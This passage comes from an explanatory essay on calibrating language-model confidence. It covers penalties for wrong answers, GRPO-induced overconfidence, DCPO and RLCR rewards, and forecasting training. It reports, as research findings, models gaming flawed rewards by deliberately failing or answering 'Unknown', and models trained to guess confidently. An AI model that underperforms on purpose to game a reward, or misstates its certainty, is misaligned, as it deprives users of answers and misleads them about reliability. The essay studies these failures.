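| Threshold $t$ | Penalty $L$ | Expected score at $p = 0.3$ | Expected score at $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The hatchery that paid a cent for each correctly sexed chick and charged 35 cents for each error used the same scheme. Its threshold was 35/36, so a sexer who could set doubtful birds aside at no cost should have done so whenever she was less than about 97% sure.

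A single threshold teaches a model only which side of it to be on. With $t$ at 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer. A range of thresholds teaches much more. Suppose an examiner picks $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and, instead of charging for mistakes, pays $t$ for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the same incentive. A model that answers whenever its confidence $c$ exceeds $t$ then scores, on average over all thresholds,

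$$yc + \int_c^1 t\,dt = \frac{1 + y - (c-y)^2}{2}$$

where $y$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for one answer. Acting on the true probability therefore gives the best expected score, and a right answer still earns more than a wrong one.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, an approach they call an open rubric. The harm a mistake does depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A model given the penalty can adjust to it, as students do in exams.

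They tested this idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and responds "I don't know" if they don't. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rubric unstated | Penalty of 1, rubric unstated | No penalty, rubric stated | Penalty of 1, rubric stated |
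|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's score for ordinary accuracy (the first column), so a developer who wants a high score has a reason not to use it. With the rubric stated, it improves every score. The improvement without a penalty is weaker evidence that it works, however, because the researchers changed the safeguard for that condition. They instructed the model always to answer, so it chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

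Stating a penalty of 1 helped all four models even without the safeguard, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models didn't adjust enough, and with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although it had been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

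Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a penalty for wrong answers. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions one and go back to guessing when it doesn't. A confidence threshold is also only as reliable as the estimate it is applied to. KataGo's 99% estimate when the ring was doomed would have passed every threshold in the experiment, so training also has to correct the confidence estimates.

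### How one model's confidence rose

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked confidence while they trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. The model attempts each problem eight times, and each attempt's reward $r$ becomes

$$A = \frac{r - m}{\sigma}$$

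where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely. If six attempts are right, each of them gets about 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.

During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Ma and colleagues calculated confidence from the model's token probabilities. Their published formula simply multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, but an average of 0.88 would be extraordinarily high for a solution hundreds of tokens long, so they probably corrected for length. They also set the penalty for drifting from the original model to zero, so it did not limit the rise in confidence.

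As a measure of overconfidence they propose the positive calibration error (PCE), which is like ECE but counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\text{PCE} = \sum_{\text{conf}(B_m) > \text{acc}(B_m)} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

ECE can fall simply because a model becomes more accurate, so the paper introduces PCE, which is meant to capture excessive confidence in wrong answers. PCE doesn't isolate those answers, though, because a bin of answers held at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, also adds to it. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests.

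| | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Word probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The ECE fell on both measures because accuracy rose by 11 points, although Ma and colleagues describe the result as a degeneration of calibration. The PCE rose for the word probabilities and fell for the stated confidence. The PCE is also hard to interpret. Its formula adds up only some of the terms in the ECE, so the PCE can never exceed the ECE, yet the second row has a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. Ma and colleagues must have calculated the PCE in some other way.

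The average confidence doesn't quite fit the other results either. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The trained model got 42.5% right on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), so an average confidence of 0.98 would imply an ECE of at least 0.555. The reported ECE is 0.370. The average confidence and the ECE probably come from different measures of confidence or different sets of answers.

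The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm. After training, the model was clearly better at mathematics, but its stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its confidence was therefore almost no help in deciding which solutions to trust.

Ma and colleagues explain the rise in confidence with a proof that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. But their appendix shows that spreading the probability over several correct solutions earns the same reward. Being certain of a correct solution also isn't overconfidence. The model becomes overconfident when it carries the same certainty over to new problems that resemble the old ones but have different answers.

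They also argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. If the model tends to be more confident in its right attempts, making those attempts more likely raises its average confidence, whereas an overconfident model needs to lower it. But their proof assumes that accuracy stays fixed while the calibration error is reduced. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy, which is presumably why the ECE fell.

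### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Their remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model write its working and answer first and then a confidence figure between 0 and 1. The answer earns 1 or 0 as before. The confidence figure $c$ earns

$$-\,\bigl|\,c - (0.5\,g + 0.5\,y)\,\bigr|$$

where $g$ is the share of the eight attempts that were right and $y$ is 1 or 0 for the attempt in question. If six attempts are right, the target is 0.875 for each of them and 0.375 for the two wrong ones. The group's share gives a steadier signal than a single success or failure, and the attempt's own result encourages the model to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. During training, the first reward adjusts the probabilities of the words in the working and answer, and the second adjusts only those in the confidence figure. Both still change the same network,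 so the separation isn't complete.

The confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that couldn't tell its six right attempts from its two wrong ones would do best to report 0.875 every time, because that minimises the average distance from the targets, even though its true chance of being right is 0.75. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training gives accurate confidence under a proper scoring rule, but the proof doesn't cover the reward they used.

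In practice the method worked well. The table again shows averages over the five mathematics tests, based on stated confidence. RLCR is a method from MIT that adds a Brier penalty to the ordinary reward.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

On AIME 2024, the model trained with DCPO gave higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 56% for the model trained with GRPO. On three programming tests, the average expected calibration error fell from 0.287 under GRPO to 0.175 under DCPO, with almost no change in accuracy.

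DCPO improves on RLCR mainly in accuracy. Ma and colleagues stress that RLCR gives up accuracy for calibration, citing AIME 2024, where RLCR got 32.8% of the problems right and GRPO got 40.0%. But over all five tests, RLCR was less than one point behind GRPO when both had to state their confidence. GRPO did better, at 60.4%, when it didn't have to. DCPO also leaves models quite overconfident on problems that are too hard for them. After DCPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 5% of the AIME 2024 problems right, with an ECE of 0.367.

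### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, reports how often leading models answer wrongly when they could have abstained. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

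The test also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of all questions, or about 70% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, which with its 11% rate implies that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%.

Which model looks better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. The last row of this table applies a penalty that neither model was working under.

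| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Some developers' models guess much less than they used to. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, the lowest share of failures that were wrong answers was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the shares for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. On a later list, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but a net score of only 20, so about 86% of its failures were wrong answers. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the current ones. They still suggest that developers can change how often models guess. They don't show how much of the guessing came from RLVR, because these models went through several kinds of training.

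A model with a hallucination rate of 70% can still be right in most of the answers it gives. About three quarters of the answers that Claude Fable 5.1 gave were right. A model that knows little can also have a low rate, and one that refused every question would score 0%. On an earlier version of the list, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

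The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration either. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to every question, says so, and gets 90% right. It is perfectly calibrated, and answering makes sense unless a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Yet its hallucination rate is 100%, because all of its failures are wrong answers rather than abstentions. Calibration error, in turn, doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always gave false answers and always stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

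### Guesses and judgements

A student who guesses in an exam doesn't claim to know the answer, because everyone involved knows that students may guess. Nobody would rely on her exam script to decide on a treatment. A model rewarded only for right answers may state a guess in the same tone as an answer it nearly always gets right, and the user has no way of knowing that it learned to answer under exam rules.

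Training has made the model right more often on problems that a checker could mark, so a process reliabilist can count many of its answers to them as justified. A guess with a 30% chance of being right isn't justified even when it turns out to be true, but the checker gives it the same marks as a justified correct answer. Every time William's coin landed tails, the checker would give him full marks for having felt sure it would.

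Over many problems, skill is rewarded more than luck, so training builds skill, but it doesn't teach the model when to suspend judgement. The chick sexers called a colleague over when they were unsure about a bird, and they had good reason to, because the hatchery charged them for errors. A model that receives a reward of 0 for "I don't know" has no such reason to suspend judgement, however good it becomes at the problems it can solve.

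## Models rewarded for stating their confidence accurately

A developer can give a model a reason to admit doubt by scoring its stated confidence along with its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to work through a question, give an answer, discuss how uncertain that answer is and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns

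$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

RLCR, the method that Ma and colleagues compared with their own, subtracts a Brier penalty for each answer from the ordinary reward. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

### Why honesty and effort both pay

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. Its average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

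The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true chance that its answer is right. That average is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% and −0.40 if it states 100%. Under the ordinary reward, the average would be 0.30 in both cases.

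The reward also favours a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose two models each get 60% of questions right. The first always states 60% confidence and earns an average reward of $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The second states 90% confidence on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and gets 90% and 30% of them right, respectively. It earns $(0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45$ on average. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second earns more because its stated confidence discriminates between answers that are likely to be right and answers that are not.

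This reward is equivalent to the exam with a randomly chosen confidence threshold, in which a test-taker's average score was $(1 + y - (c-y)^2)/2$. Doubling that score and subtracting 1 gives $R$. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, every reward under which accurate confidence and effort never lower the model's average reward is equivalent to an exam of this kind, though some thresholds can count more than others.

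Small changes to the formula can ruin it. Without the first term, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average even if it states 70%. It could lose nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. Keeping the first term but doubling the penalty gives a best average reward of

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

At $p = 0.3$ this is −0.12, again worse than failing on purpose. The table shows the average reward when the model states its true chance of success. Failing on purpose and stating 0% confidence earns 0 under all of these rewards.

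| Chance of being right | Ordinary reward | With Brier penalty | With doubled Brier penalty | With log penalty | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

If the Brier penalty has weight $k$, the best average reward is $p - kp(1-p)$. For very small $p$ this is close to $(1-k)p$, so with any weight above 1, a model gets more reward on the hardest questions by failing deliberately. Damani and colleagues use a weight of exactly 1, the largest that avoids this problem.

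Even the safe version gives little reward for progress on hard problems. A model that raises its chance of answering correctly from 10% to 20% gains 0.03 on average, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. A model that goes from 80% to 90% gains 0.17.

### Trained questions and unfamiliar ones

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on two paragraphs of supplied text. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs from equal shares of the questions, so the model could answer some questions only from memory or by guessing. Then they tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

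| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| New reward (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward cut the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the unfamiliar datasets it roughly halved the base model's calibration error to 0.21, which is still large enough that an answer's stated confidence could easily be 20 points too high.

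Ordinary training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 and raised it only on the unfamiliar datasets, although Damani and colleagues write that it hurts calibration. If the trained model had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have equalled its share of wrong answers and its AUROC would have been 0.50. Its actual results were almost exactly these on both HotpotQA and the unfamiliar datasets. Before training, its average confidence was about 93% on both, assuming that it was overconfident throughout. So ordinary training seems to have raised confidence to the maximum on all the datasets, while accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA and hardly at all on the others.

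The separate confidence model in the third row is a second network trained on labels to predict whether the first network's answers were right. It did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA. In another experiment, which used mathematics problems for training, it matched RLCR's ECE on mathematics (0.10) and had better discrimination (0.78 against 0.67). But on unfamiliar tasks, RLCR had the lower ECE (0.25 against 0.33) and slightly better discrimination. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR carries over better because the same network solves the problem and judges the solution, or because its confidence has to adjust as its answers improve during training. They didn't test these explanations separately.

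When the RLCR model was told to skip its written discussion of uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write such a discussion lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The discussion helps a little, but most of the improvement comes from the reward.

### Models that learned to fail

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under several badly designed rewards to test whether models would exploit them. With a Brier or log penalty and no reward for correctness, its accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. The other results were less uniform. The table gives accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and on the hard questions in two mathematics datasets.

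| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| With log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the doubled penalty lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the reward calculation, since failing on purpose raises the expected reward only where the model is likely to be wrong. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

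The mathematics results fit less well. On hard BigMath problems, where the ordinary model was right less than a third of the time, the doubled penalty made hardly any difference. On DeepMath the model gave up completely, even on easy problems it could otherwise get right 53% of the time. The formula shows when failing earns a higher reward, but Tan and colleagues leave open whether training will lead a model to fail in those cases.

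Most users would rather a model replied "Unknown" than gave an answer with a 2% chance of being right, and Kalai and colleagues want tests to stop penalizing that reply. The badly designed rewards are harmful because they lead models to reply "Unknown" even to questions they could often have answered correctly.

Reducing the weight of a log penalty can make it safe in practice. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19, at which a model expects more reward from deliberately failing than from trying only when its chance of being right is below about 1.3%. The model's accuracy stayed close to normal.

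### Rewards that lean one way

Two rewards can both be highest for accurate confidence but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Under the Brier penalty, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.04 on average if it states either 90% or 50% instead of 70%. Tan and colleagues also tried a reward that gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. Stating 70% is still best, but stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. They also built rewards that penalize underconfidence more than overconfidence.

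This lean matters only because real training doesn't get models to always find the best confidence figure. It then affects whether a model ends up overconfident or underconfident. Across three small models, rewards that penalised overclaiming more heavily generally led to less overconfidence. The one exception was a model that often failed to write its answers in the required format, which distorted its accuracy.

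A developer of a medical assistant might well choose a reward that penalises overclaiming more heavily. But this one lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33%, compared with 53% under the ordinary reward. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies under their safe rewards as largely similar, which is true of most of them but not of this one. Accuracy may have fallen because this reward gives even less for effort on hard problems than the Brier version does. With a 30% chance of being right, a model that reports its confidence accurately receives an average reward of 0.05, compared with 0.09 under the Brier version.

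### Repairs to the method

Other groups have since trained models with Damani and colleagues' reward and got similar results. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same Qwen model on HotpotQA. The ordinary reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.54 to 0.43 but raised it on unfamiliar tasks from 0.49 to 0.60, while RLCR lowered these errors to 0.07 and 0.20. When they trained on mathematics instead, RLCR gave accuracy about two points lower than the ordinary reward did. With a Llama model the difference was seven points, a larger loss than in the original experiment.

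Lee and Lee thought that overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks might come from flawed reasoning that the model never checks, so they had the model state its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer separately. Their reward penalises a gap between the two figures when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. After training on mathematics with this reward, the Qwen model had an ECE of 0.16 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.20 under RLCR, and regained most of the lost accuracy.

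The extra penalties also favour underconfidence, which may explain part of the gain. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximises its expected reward by stating 40%. The reward is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule, although the bias could be useful for a model that tends to be overconfident.

Another weakness of models trained this way is that they use very few different confidence figures. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that right and wrong answers often shared the same stated confidence. On programming problems, a model trained with Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, gave its highest figure to half of its answers, so a user who wanted to accept only the best quarter could not have used the figures to pick them out.

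Fan and colleagues set aside two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate the model's confidence from their relative probability. The result can take any value between 0 and 1. Training can only score a figure that the model writes as text, such as "0.9", but when the figure is calculated from the model's probabilities, the algorithm can measure how far it was from the target and adjust the weights to reduce the error, which for a human learner would be called a correction rather than a reward.

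On mathematics, 98.6% of the half of the answers in which the model was most confident were correct with this method, compared with 95.8% with DCPO and 95.2% with RLCR. On programming problems, the figures were 88.5%, 86.3% and 80.9%, a smaller improvement over DCPO but a larger one over RLCR. The training target is the same kind of mixture that DCPO uses, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee calibration.

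A model's confidence in different answers to the same question can also be inconsistent. If only one answer can be right, the figures shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the figures. After RLCR, the sums were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. In one example, a patient is coughing up blood and has a fever, and the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward includes the average Brier penalty over all the answers. When only one answer can be right, training also requires the confidences to add up to no more than 100%. On a set of medical cases, this model listed more of the accepted diagnoses than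 a model trained to give a single answer and sampled three times, but its first diagnosis was right less often (43% against 55%).

### When events supply the answer

In forecasting, the model gives the probability of an event that someone else has specified, such as a candidate winning an election. It can't choose an event that is certain not to happen, so the Brier penalty can safely be the whole reward. The reward depends on whether the event later happens, so it needs no human rater or answer key.

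Such training can still go wrong because of a detail in the algorithm. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traced the problem to the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. Half the model's attempts forecast 0.7 and the other half forecast 0.9. The table shows how training would treat the forecast of 0.9 under a Brier reward.

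| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, training correctly moves the model away from 0.9, because the occasional large loss outweighs the frequent small gains. The division makes gains and losses the same size. Training then favours 0.9 simply because it is closer to the outcome 70% of the time. For the same reason, it favours 0.99 over 0.9, so the model's forecasts move towards certainty.

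Bereket and Leskovec showed this using a log reward on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With the division, the model gave nearly every event the lowest or highest probability available, and its ECE was 0.24. Removing the division brought the ECE below 0.01, and two other algorithms that don't divide this way did equally well. All four methods predicted the more likely outcome equally often, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

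Bereket and Leskovec repeated the test with data from a real experiment in which biologists reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured the effects on cells. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to estimate the chance that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a given feature of the cell. On genes left out of the training data, the ECE was 0.29 with the division and no more than 0.04 without it. These figures come from a set with equal numbers of strong effects and clear non-effects. Strong effects are rare in the full data, so a model that was well calibrated on the balanced set would predict far too many of them in an ordinary laboratory.

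The same bias could affect questions with fixed answers. If all of a model's attempts give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, like forecasts of one event. Tan and colleagues left the division out of their training.

### Training on the news

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model received headlines from before a certain date and gave a probability, which was rewarded using the Brier score. It saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast.

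The division caused trouble here too. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily bad, but some of these were hard to defend. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote that this was extremely unlikely and then gave it a probability of exactly zero. Removing the division made the model begin to lapse into gibberish and mix Chinese into its English, so the researchers added penalties for this.

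They tested the best versions on 1,265 later questions, after training on 10,000 real questions and 100,000 that a computer had generated.

| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained model, another algorithm, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

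Learning from outcomes made a fairly small model at least as accurate as a leading model of the time, and better calibrated. The market's forecasts were still much better. However, simulated one-share bets on the trained model's forecasts made a profit even after an allowance for fees, so its forecasts contained information that the market price didn't reflect.

### Against human forecasters

AI forecasters have improved quickly since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model it had tested, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, still ranked its professional forecasters ahead of every AI system and expected them to stay ahead until about mid-2027.

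By July the Forecasting Research Institute had changed its assessment, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

The claim of parity depends on an indirect comparison that requires adjusting scores for difficulty, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench makes this adjustment, and takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that this extrapolation gets less reliable over time, and plans a new round with human forecasters.

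Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, raised further objections before the July claim. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data may matter more than judgement. Developers also enter many systems, so one may come out ahead by chance. Superforecasters still led clearly on market questions at that time, by 80.3 to 75.8, according to its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

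On those market questions, entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous post, that of the 527 forecasters on the list in August, none had demonstrably beaten the price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests, and 442 had done worse. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest. A system that just repeated the price would therefore have scored better than most.

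Tournament results have limits too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares them to exhibition matches and says that AI forecasters are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning. It is also unclear how well they handle conditional forecasts, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that experts think they still trail the top superforecasters. Conditional questions are also harder to learn from, because a forecast can't be checked if its condition never occurs.

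None of this shows how much training on outcomes contributes to the leading systems' performance. Most of them combine general language models with specialised software. Their developers can test a system on past events, giving it only the information available at the time, and change its instructions if it does badly. The developers are then learning from outcomes, perhaps more than the model is.

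### Whether a single figure is justified

Suppose an RLCR model answers a question and states 70% confidence. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that the answer is already right or wrong, so its objective chance of being right is either 1 or 0. The 70% can only reflect what the model can detect about the answer. To be calibrated, it must match the share of right answers in some group that includes this answer.

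A model's answer and its stated confidence can also differ in whether they are justified. If the model states 30% confidence in a guess, the guess is still unjustified, but the model no longer presents it as a judgement, and the claim that it has a 30% chance of being right may be justified. A process reliabilist needs to adapt the theory slightly to say this, because a confidence of 30% isn't true or false in the way that a belief is. Calibration seems to be the natural substitute for truth.

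Whether a model is calibrated also depends on which answers are counted. Suppose a model states 70% confidence for every HotpotQA question, and is right 90% of the time when both paragraphs are present and 50% of the time when one is missing. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. Yet 70% is off by 20 points for each kind, and anyone who could see that a paragraph was missing ought to trust the answer less. Buijsman's proposal to count only similar cases correctly implies that 70% confidence is not justified for either kind.

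RLCR does better than this in principle, because it rewards a model more for telling such questions apart, but how much better depends on what the model can detect. After training, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The stated confidence therefore carries some information about the particular answer, but much less than an ECE of 0.03 might suggest. The main reason to trust a stated "70%" is still the model's record on the whole set.

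An internalist would ask whether the model has reasons for its confidence figure. The model writes out some reasons, which may be good ones, such as that the text never mentions the person in the question. But the model was still fairly well calibrated when it skipped this discussion, so these written reasons can't be the whole basis for the figure. Bereket and Leskovec likewise warn that calibrated predictions needn't reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty in the model's written working.

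A user who knows the model's record of calibration has good reason to treat its 70% confidence as a 70% chance of being right, if her question resembles those in the record. She should probably trust the figure less if the question comes from a field the record doesn't cover. She should also use any relevant information that the model lacked. For example, a doctor wouldn't rely on a calibrated 70% chance of pneumonia if a blood test the model hadn't seen had ruled it out.

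Some errors in a model's stated confidence can be found without a record of outcomes. The forecast of exactly zero for Trump's press event was unjustified even if he never said "Ukraine", because the model had called the outcome extremely unlikely, not impossible. And if a model gives one answer 80% and, when asked again, gives a conflicting answer 70%, at least one of those figures is too high, whichever answer is right.

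## Where the comparison with human learners breaks down

Philosophers developed their accounts of justification for people, who learn much of their skill first-hand and keep learning as they work. Language models do neither in the same way. Most of the differences between models and people make it harder to call a model's judgements justified, but one makes a model easier to test than a person.

### Competence built from other people's words

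A nurse who senses that an infant has an infection has watched many infants, whereas a language model that lists the same warning signs has only processed what nurses and doctors wrote about them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe the vast store of information acquired in pretraining as a key feature of models. Much of what a model produces therefore resembles what a person has learned from someone else's word, which philosophers call testimony.

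Relying on testimony isn't a defect in itself. As Marchal and colleagues point out, nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so people depend on scientists, journalists and other experts. Philosophers disagree about whether listeners need independent reasons to trust a speaker, but most agree that listeners should stop trusting someone who shows clear signs of being unreliable.

Human learners can judge whether to believe a source, but pretraining has no step for this. It penalises a model for failing to predict a conspiracy theorist's next word just as it does for failing to predict an astronomer's. To predict both, the model has to learn that they write differently, but pretraining doesn't teach it to favour the astronomer's claims, so that preference has to come from later training.

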